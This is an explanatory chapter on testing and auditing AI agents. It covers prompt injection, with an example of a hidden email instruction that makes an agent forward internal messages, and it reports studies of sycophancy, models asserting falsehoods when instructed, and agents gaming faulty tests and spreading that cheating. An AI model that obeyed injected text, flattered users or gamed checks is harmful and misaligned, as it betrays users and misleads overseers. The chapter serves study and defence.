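The agent's observation is everything in its *context window*, the text and images the model can process at once. This includes the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. An action is a reply or a tool call, such as a web search, a command or a payment. The model writes each action as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the probability of action a given observation o is

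π(a | o) = Π_i π(token_i | o, token_1, …, token_{i−1}).

A language-model agent's weights normally stay fixed after release, like those of a frozen game-playing policy. Its observation grows with every step and includes its own earlier output, so an early mistake can affect later decisions.

Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly human text, which is a form of imitation learning. They then use reinforcement learning, which is how OpenAI's models learn to reason before answering, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The reward can come from human ratings or from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and tests as a proxy for working code.

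### Commands hidden in ordinary text

In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places an instruction in material that an agent will read while doing another task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, it reads the instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing which of them use an agent.

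This is an attack through the observations, but it requires much less access than most of those described earlier. Anyone who can send an email or post a product review can put text in front of an agent, without having the model's weights or a connection to its sensors, and no budget ε limits how much the attacker can change the observation.

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens. Database software had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers solved it with prepared statements, which fix the command first and then treat whatever the user types as data. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can mark which text comes from the user and which from a web page, but the model has to learn to use those marks, and training can't guarantee that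 it always will.

Deleting every instruction from incoming text wouldn't work either, because an agent sometimes needs to follow instructions it reads. A user might ask it to install a program by following the steps in its manual, for example, and a sentence that is a legitimate step in that task can be an attack in another.

Limiting what the agent can do is more dependable. Anthropic warns that any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is vulnerable. An agent without a tool for sending messages can't forward an inbox, no matter what instructions it reads, but it also can't answer the user's email.

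Anthropic adds two layers of protection around its model. One checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and the other blocks dangerous actions before they are carried out. As with two backdoor detectors, the second layer helps less if it misses the same attacks as the first, and an attacker who can test attacks against both may find wording that neither catches.

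### Measuring injection

A prompt-injection benchmark gives the agent a legitimate task and the attacker a separate goal. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes how the main benchmarks measure success at both, since an agent that refused to read anything would resist every attack but be useless. One of them, WASP, also distinguishes an agent that starts to follow the injected instruction from one that completes the attacker's goal.

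Success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. If p_i is the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario i, and attempts are independent, the average chance of at least one success in k attempts across N scenarios is

(1/N) Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^k].

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success in every scenario, an attacker who makes 15 attempts succeeds 54% of the time. If instead each attempt has a 50% chance in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine, the single-attempt average is still 5%, but the average can't exceed 10% however many attempts the attacker makes.

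Real results fall between these extremes. According to VentureBeat, an Anthropic system card published in February 2026 describes a setting without safeguards where a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If all scenarios had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

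### Success rates in late 2026

The newest models resist these attacks much better than their predecessors. The security firm Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with 1,810 attacks from public competitions, covering coding, tool use and computer control. The estimated success rate with 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal test, which counts individual attacks, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

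The Gray Swan result is the more informative of the two. OpenAI's internal injection tests use GPT-Red, the automated attacker it also trains its models against, so a model may do well on them partly because it was trained on similar attacks. But the Gray Swan competition attacks date from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to it. A skilled attacker targeting Astra might succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

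Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 was its most robust model to date on a Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios. The company tested the model as customers receive it, which means an older model may answer if a safety filter blocks a request. The result therefore reflects the whole product, not just Fable 5.1's weights. Anthropic announced a newer version on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

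Defences against prompt injection have not improved steadily. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised Anthropic for quietly reporting weaker injection defences in Mythos 5 beneath a reassuring headline. It found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 seldom failed against attacks made directly through chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools or outside content.

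Independent tests across many models are less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026) combined 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and recorded 41,824 attack runs on 19 models. A substantial share of the attacks worked, more capable models were not necessarily more robust, and models rarely refused the injected instruction openly. Filters built to catch harmful chat messages did poorly on instructions buried in files and web pages. The best single defence was to give the agent firmer instructions about untrusted text, though the effect on its ordinary work varied between models. The security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in showing that attacks work, but even one success would show that the model isn't immune.

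Comparisons between different developers' models are not very reliable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan took 85 recorded agent runs, inserted an attack at one point in each and let the new model continue from there. A model may behave oddly when continuing a run that another model began. Gray Swan had also trained its attacking agent against Claude models, which could make other models look safer than they are.

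More attacks do not necessarily improve training or testing. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on a larger set of attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain one attack repeated thousands of times. Similarly, KataGo's developers trained it on many versions of the cyclic attack, but other versions still worked.

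In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Attack success rates have since fallen a lot, but an 8.5% chance of success over 15 attempts is still high for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

### How a reward model turns a preference into a habit

Human raters can't score every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a *reward model* to predict their judgements. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that

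P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

fits the recorded choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. To stop it from drifting too far, developers usually add a penalty with weight β for departing from the original model. The ideal result is a policy that gives answer y to question x with probability proportional to

π_original(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

This formula shows how training can magnify a slight preference. Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with the user over an equally good one that doesn't in 55% of comparisons. The difference in reward is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the original model agreed half the time and β is 0.1, the trained model agrees 88% of the time. With β at 0.05, it agrees 98% of the time. Real training rarely reaches the formula's optimum, but it also makes the model agree more often.

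*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed human preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

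In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and endorsed poor decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in trials with a small number of users.

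Models can also defer to a developer's instructions, not only to a user's opinions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 asserts something false more often than other recent Claude models when a developer's standing instructions ask it to, if it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless.

### Reward models and dialect

Raters may also prefer some ways of speaking. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on paired texts in African American Language and what the paper calls White Mainstream English. On average, the models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately for the African American Language texts. They also often gave those texts lower scores than the mainstream versions, and favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American Language.

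Some of the texts came from machine translation, which can produce phrases no speaker would use, so bad writing could explain part of the penalty. But the researchers also used texts written by people.

A lower score for a dialect does not show that a finished agent will serve its speakers worse. A language model trained on such scores would learn to avoid the dialect in its own replies, which some users might prefer. The dialect's speakers face a more direct risk when a company uses a reward model to judge text they have written, such as job applications or essays.

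### Changing only the name

The simplest way to test a language model for discrimination is to submit the same résumé many times, changing only the applicant's name, and compare the model's scores. This method resembles the paired ads used on Facebook. Names suggest race and gender, though they can also suggest age or social class.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower ones. These differences would change the chance of being hired by an estimated one to three percentage points.

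*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger gap in lending. When the researchers varied the race and credit score on real loan applications, Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher than White applicants to get the same approval rate. Telling the model to decide without bias almost eliminated the gap in approvals.

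Such an instruction may not be enough in practice. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that similar instructions removed the bias in simple hiring tests. They then added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and a requirement to interview only the strongest candidates. Gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared, this time favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men, and the instructions no longer removed them. Editing the model's internal representations of race and gender usually brought the gap below 1%.

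The reversed gap could come from training meant to counteract the older bias, though nobody has shown that it does. It would still be discrimination against the applicants who lose out. Given these results, a finding of no gap means little if the test used a bare résumé and a one-line prompt. Small tests can also miss real gaps. If about half of applicants get an interview, detecting a two-percentage-point difference with 80% reliability takes roughly 9,800 independent decisions per group, although using identical résumés for both groups can reduce that number.

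All three studies used models that developers have since replaced. Anthropic's September 2026 results are newer, but they come from a reading test called the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Some of its questions lack the information needed for an answer, such as which of two people, one old and one young, was forgetful. Mythos 5.1 correctly declined to guess every time. When the text identified the person, the model's bias score was −0.91%, meaning it was slightly less likely to answer correctly when the right answer fitted a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.77%, a slight bias in the other direction. These scores are close to zero, but a model that answers such questions fairly could still rate two identical résumés differently.

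### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one language model on text that another has written. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this can pass on traits that do not appear in the text. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on those lists. After training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

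Students also picked up worse traits. The researchers trained a teacher to give harmful answers, then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to about 10% of a set of ordinary questions, while the original model almost never did.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified version of the researchers' proof explains why. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from and θ_T the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training text change as the weights change. If the teacher has moved only a little, its outputs differ from the student's by about J(θ_T − θ₀). One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

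η JᵀJ(θ_T − θ₀),

where η is the step size. The dot product of this movement with the teacher's own change, θ_T − θ₀, is η‖J(θ_T − θ₀)‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the text is about. A model with different starting weights has no such guarantee.

A hiring agent trained on text from an older version of the same model could therefore inherit that version's bias, even if the company deleted every mention of race and gender from the text. Cloud and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that a buyer should find out which model wrote the training text as well as inspect it.

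### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also influence one another after training, when they read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty, so correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

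In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. The table shows how often they cheated in several situations.

| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contained only honest work | 4% |
| Record contained a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Record contained a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

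In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' previous work. Every network contained one agent planted to cheat and 64 planted to be honest, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

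The gap between 44% and 2% may overstate the influence of neighbours. An agent that began to cheat could have passed the habit to its neighbours and, if it kept cheating, would then have counted as an agent with a cheating neighbour. The experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are better evidence of cause and effect. Agents were far more likely to copy the same cheat when the record marked it as accepted.

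Agents did not always keep cheating. In one experiment, of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work. A Google DeepMind study described by tbreak suggests that the behaviour isn't unique to this setup. In that study, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in the proof checker, and fake solutions to all the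 remaining problems spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes and complained about them without human prompting.

A filter for prompt injections would have found nothing in Vaid's experiments, because nobody hid an instruction in the record. Warnings from honest agents worked better. When planted honest agents in the networks told others the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%. In smaller teams, a warning helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated after reading it.

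## Testing a policy before and during deployment

Vaid could count how often agents cheated because every experiment contained a faulty test whose location was known in advance. An auditor usually doesn't know which fault to look for and can run only a limited number of trials. A *deployment audit* is a structured examination of a policy, before or during use, by its developer or an outside party. In the simplest kind, the auditor runs the policy on randomly chosen cases and counts the failures.

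### Counting clean runs

If a policy fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

If a policy fails independently with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. After n clean runs, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean runs. At five minutes a trip, a delivery robot would need more than 28 years of continuous driving, or 100 robots would need about 15 weeks. If one run fails, the same bound requires about 4.7 million runs in total, with no further failures.

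Real fleets can collect that much evidence, but slowly. If a failure never occurred in Waymo's 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, those rides would bound its rate at about one in 510,000. The bound assumes that the software stayed the same all month, and it applies to other cities only if they present the same situations.

The bound also covers only cases drawn at random, so it does not apply to cases an attacker picks, for example by painting a line leading into the canal.

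### Searching for failures

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed that random testing can be misleading. They trained simulated humanoids to stay on their feet, and the median one fell once in 110,000 episodes. Training had taken under 300,000 episodes, but a tester would need about 330,000 for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. A tester who ran 33,000 episodes would have about a three in four chance of seeing no falls.

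Their alternative is a network f(x) that predicts the chance of failure from a starting condition x, such as the position of the humanoid's joints or the shape of a race track. The finished policy fails too rarely to provide examples, so the network learns from earlier, weaker versions of the same policy, whose failures the developer recorded during training. The search then works as follows:

1. Draw many starting conditions at random.
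2. Run the policy from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
3. Repeat with a new draw until the policy fails.

The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, across five trained policies for each task.

| Task | Random testing | Replaying failures from training | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | – | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

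For the humanoid, using the predictor cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train it. Replaying old failures is easier to set up, but it found no failures for one of the five humanoids because the policy had learned to handle every case it had previously failed.

Finding a failure doesn't reveal how common failures are. For that, the researchers used importance sampling, the reweighting method behind the AI Clinician's estimated value. The auditor picks hard cases more often than they occur, then gives each result the weight

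w(x) = P(x) / Q(x),

where P is how often case x occurs in normal use and Q is how often the auditor tests it. Suppose 1% of the robot's routes are hard, and the auditor spends 500 of 1,000 tests on them. Each hard test gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the robot fails on 10 hard routes and no easy ones, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.02 / 1,000, or one in 5,000. A thousand random trips would have produced 0.2 failures on average.

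In the experiments, this method needed 15,000 episodes on the humanoid task to come within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. On the driving task, it needed 750 episodes, compared with 11,000 for random testing.

The estimate depends on the predictor being roughly right about the easy cases. In the robot example, 500 clean trips on easy routes can only rule out a failure rate above 0.6% on those routes, which is 30 times the estimated total. If the predictor has overlooked a danger there, the estimate will probably be far too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that the method assumes weaker versions of a policy fail in similar ways to the final one. A backdoor added by editing the finished weights would break that assumption.

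### Finding the likeliest accident

Uesato and colleagues chose only the starting condition. *Adaptive stress testing* also chooses what happens at each later step, such as a gust of wind or another driver's turn. It trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, like the adversarial policies described earlier, but adds a reward for staying realistic. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, gave their attacker a total reward of

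R_E (if there is a failure) − d (if there is not) + Σ log p(x_t | s_t),

where R_E is a fixed bonus, d is the distance by which the attacker missed causing a collision, and p(x_t | s_t) is the probability of the disturbance x_t in state s_t. The last term makes improbable disturbances expensive, so the search looks for the likeliest route to a failure. Without it, the attacker could always have another car swerve into the policy's path at the last moment.

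The team tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. It isn't a neural network, but the search treats it as a black box. In 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the search brought them within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Random simulation with the same computing time found no such case. (The 18% is not an accident rate, because the encounters started from dangerous positions and the search then made them worse.)

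Many of the failures happened only when pilots did very unusual things, but one failure in the three-aircraft tests pointed to a design fault. The aircraft coordinated in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then told all of them to follow the same climb rate, which didn't separate them. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

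The team also looked for encounters that one system handled and another didn't. Out of 2,700 starting positions, they found 10 where ACAS X failed and the older system, TCAS, did not, and 22 where the reverse was true. A developer could use the same comparison to find what a software update has made worse.

When adaptive stress testing finds no failure, either no failure is reachable or the search missed one. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method also tends to find accidents no driver could have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. They found more failures, and more varied ones, when they built knowledge of driving into the search.

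### Two recent tools

Developers who want to run such tests have had to write much of the code themselves. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) offer an open-source tool that wraps around a standard simulator and can change the situation, the observations or both at any step. They tried it on a publicly available policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, varying only the initial push on the craft. Random testing, an evolutionary search and a search that keeps modifying promising inputs found failures in different places, so a developer who used only one of these methods would have missed some.

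The tool also supports *metamorphic testing*, which compares a policy's performance in two related cases when nobody knows the correct action. For example, if a policy can balance a pole that starts at a steep angle, it should also balance one that starts closer to upright. Gross and colleagues found over 100 cases where a trained policy handled the harder start but failed the easier one. This result depends on the start closer to upright actually being easier, which may not always be true. If a pole leans left while swinging right, starting closer to upright may make it harder to balance, because it has less distance to travel before it falls to the right.

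Gimitest doesn't yet run tests in parallel, and it hasn't been studied with outside simulators such as Carla, which is widely used for self-driving cars. Its demonstrations all use small games and control problems.

A framework from the research organisation MITRE ranks the parts of an observation by how much damage an attacker could do by altering them. Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, tested it on a game they built, in which a policy directs four hackers against a network of eight nodes that defend one another. The procedure has four steps:

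1. Record 10,000 moments from the policy's games.
2. At each one, alter a single number in the observation.
3. If this changes the policy's action, play out the rest of the game without further interference.
4. Compare the result with the original game, and average by type of observation and by time step.

Eight of the ten most damaging changes concerned which nodes defended which. The worst altered whether node 3 appeared to defend node 2. Altering that value in the first two steps tended to help the policy, while altering it at steps 10 and 15 did the most harm. A developer could use a ranking of these changes to decide which sensor needs a backup.

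The study also tested attacks designed on one policy against other policies. Against two policies trained with the DQN algorithm, these reused attacks never produced the action the attacker wanted. Attacks designed on those two policies did so 45.8% of the time for one and 2.3% for the other. An auditor who relied on reused attacks would have badly overestimated the first policy's resistance.

These results come from a single game, with one number altered each time it was played and no test of any defence. An attacker who plans several changes in sequence could do more damage than the ranking suggests.

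### How many decisions a bias test needs

A test for bias has to measure a difference between groups, which takes more data than most people expect. With n decisions per group and a favourable rate near p, the variance of the difference between two groups' rates is about 2p(1 − p)/n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d, using the usual 5% threshold for false alarms, an auditor needs

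n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

decisions in each group. For a gap of 2 percentage points around a rate of 10%, that is 16 × 0.09 / 0.0004 = 3,600. Halving the gap to 1 point raises it to 14,400.

Small groups are the hardest to check. A very large comparison group roughly halves the number of decisions needed from the smaller group, to 1,800 in this example. But if the smaller group makes up 2% of applicants, the auditor still needs 90,000 applications in total. Testing many groups also produces false alarms, on average one for every 20 comparisons with no real gap.

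Paired tests, like those on Meta's ads or the résumés with changed names, need fewer cases. But they measure the policy's response to invented cases, and real applicants may differ in ways the auditor didn't think to include.

### Estimating each group's return from old records

Before release, a new policy has no record of its own. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates its return from decisions that an older policy or a person made. Applied to one group g, the basic estimate is

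V_g = (1/n_g) Σ w_i G_i,

where n_g is the number of records from that group, G_i is the return in record i, and w_i is the importance weight described earlier, the product over all steps of π_new/π_old. The amount of usable evidence is closer to the *effective sample size*,

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

than to the number of records.

If each record contains five decisions, and at each one the old policy chose the new policy's preferred action half the time, only one record in 32 matches the new policy on all five. The larger group's 50,000 records include about 1,560 usable ones, but the smaller group's 1,000 include only 31. If about 10% of cases end badly, the margin of error for that rate is 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and 11 for the smaller. A new policy could double the smaller group's rate of bad outcomes without the evaluation reliably detecting it.

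A biased old policy makes the shortage worse. If it sent a counsellor to patients in one group half the time and to patients in another 10% of the time, then two counselling sessions in a row appear in 25% of the first group's records and 1% of the second's. The records therefore contain the least evidence about the treatment that the second group was denied. An auditor can estimate the missing outcomes with a statistical model, but most of the data behind those estimates will come from the first group. A small, closely watched trial may be the only way to get a reliable answer.

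### What different kinds of access reveal

An auditor who can only submit cases to a policy can run random trials, paired tests and black-box searches. Other materials allow different checks.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Measure responses to chosen cases | Effects on real users; triggers that nobody tries |
| Logs | Compare real outcomes by group | Whether the logs are complete; results of actions the policy never took |
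| Weights | Run gradient attacks; scan for backdoors | Who or what caused a fault |
| Training records | Check the reward, the data and who could alter them | What the policy actually learned |

None of these fully replaces the others. For example, training records would not have exposed the agents that ran past the coin, and Guidehouse could not check Meta's counts without the underlying logs. Even with access to the weights, TrojAI's detectors relied on labelled policies for comparison.

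Companies have reasons to refuse deeper access, such as protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. They can reduce these risks by letting auditors run tests on company machines without copying anything. The auditor should also record a cryptographic hash of the weights to check later that the company deployed the same policy it submitted for testing.

### Monitoring after release

Test results apply to one version of a policy in one set of conditions. If the developer retrains the policy, the three million clean runs don't count for the new version. If the delivery robot's owner expands into a hillier district, the mix of routes changes, and the old average may not hold even though the policy is the same.

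A monitor can track a policy's observations, actions and eventual results separately for each group. Changes in observations and actions show up quickly. Results matter more, but a lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays.

The sample-size formula also shows how long monitoring takes to detect a problem. If the hillside district has 40 deliveries a day and its rate of failed deliveries rises from 10% to 12%, the operator will need about three months of data to detect the change reliably. A rise to 20% would take about five days. Checking daily with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Operators therefore have to choose between reacting late to small changes and investigating many that aren't real.

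The monitor also needs data that the policy didn't select for itself, unlike the patrol records in the policing example.

Good documentation helps people work out why a change occurred. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues propose a document that developers update for as long as the system runs. It records what the system is trained to increase, the assumptions behind that choice, how the system might change its surroundings, and every revision with the reason for it. They drew up examples for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic controller.

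Such a report would show when someone changed the delivery robot's collision penalty from −50 to −30. That edit moved the robot from the canal back to the market square, and an investigator with only the crash records might take months to find it. However, the developer writes the report, so an outsider still has to check it against the code. Gilbert and colleagues offer a format and examples, but nobody seems to have tested whether the reports prevent failures.

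### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

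The audit calculates an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 20% of men and 16% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. Ratios for small groups are unstable. With 50 female applicants, selecting ten instead of eight would raise the ratio from 0.8 to 1. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids publishing noisy figures but leaves the tool's treatment of those applicants unchecked.

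*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure only one type of bias, and only for race and gender, not age or disability. Of the 391 employers it checked, 18 had published audits. The other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify.

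This makes the law hard to enforce. In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA. Applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. The city also struggled most when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

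Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They advise employers to expect stricter enforcement, though their firm sells these audits and would benefit from it. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has become more aggressive in general under a new commissioner, with more money and staff. It isn't clear how much of that effort concerns hiring tools.

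### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses captured bias and adversarial attacks in separate articles. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to use data that adequately represent the people concerned, and to look for and reduce biases that could lead to discrimination. It's less clear how this applies to a policy trained by trial and error in a simulator, where the policy's own actions generate most of the data.

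Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes as threats. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Lawmakers postponed the rules in 2026, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

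- December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring
- August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate

Annex III mentions software that places targeted job advertisements, so the first date may apply to a system like Meta's when it delivers job ads. The list doesn't mention housing ads. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules.

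The Act doesn't specify a maximum failure rate, a maximum gap between groups or an attack budget. Technical standards are meant to supply these details, and a system built to the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. A developer who wants to comply early therefore has to guess how much testing regulators will consider enough.

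Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes only postponed those demands. People worried about weak protection could also object to the delay, since companies can deploy these systems for another year or more before the rules apply.

### Whether audits give false assurance

Some critics argue that a weak audit is worse than none. Uesato and colleagues warn that standard testing can create a false sense of safety when failures are rare. Commercial incentives make this more likely, because the company being audited usually pays the auditor and decides what to disclose. In New York, an employer can truthfully say a tool was audited whatever its impact ratio, and many applicants will take that to mean the tool is fair. A company might also rely on a clean result to remove a human check that would have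 caught mistakes.

Defenders can reply that the problem is how people interpret a pass. A fault that an audit finds is real, however narrow the audit was. Obermeyer and colleagues' study, for example, led the manufacturer to test a better label. Other people can also check published results. Because the settlement and Guidehouse's reports were public, Imana and colleagues could examine what Meta's targets left out.

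The critics are right about audits that calculate one fixed number and require no action, as New York's do. Their argument is weaker when the auditor looks for failures and publishes the methods, because readers can then see what the auditor didn't try. Even then, a policy that does well in one search can do badly in the next, as the Go program with a vision transformer did once researchers retrained the attacker to beat it.
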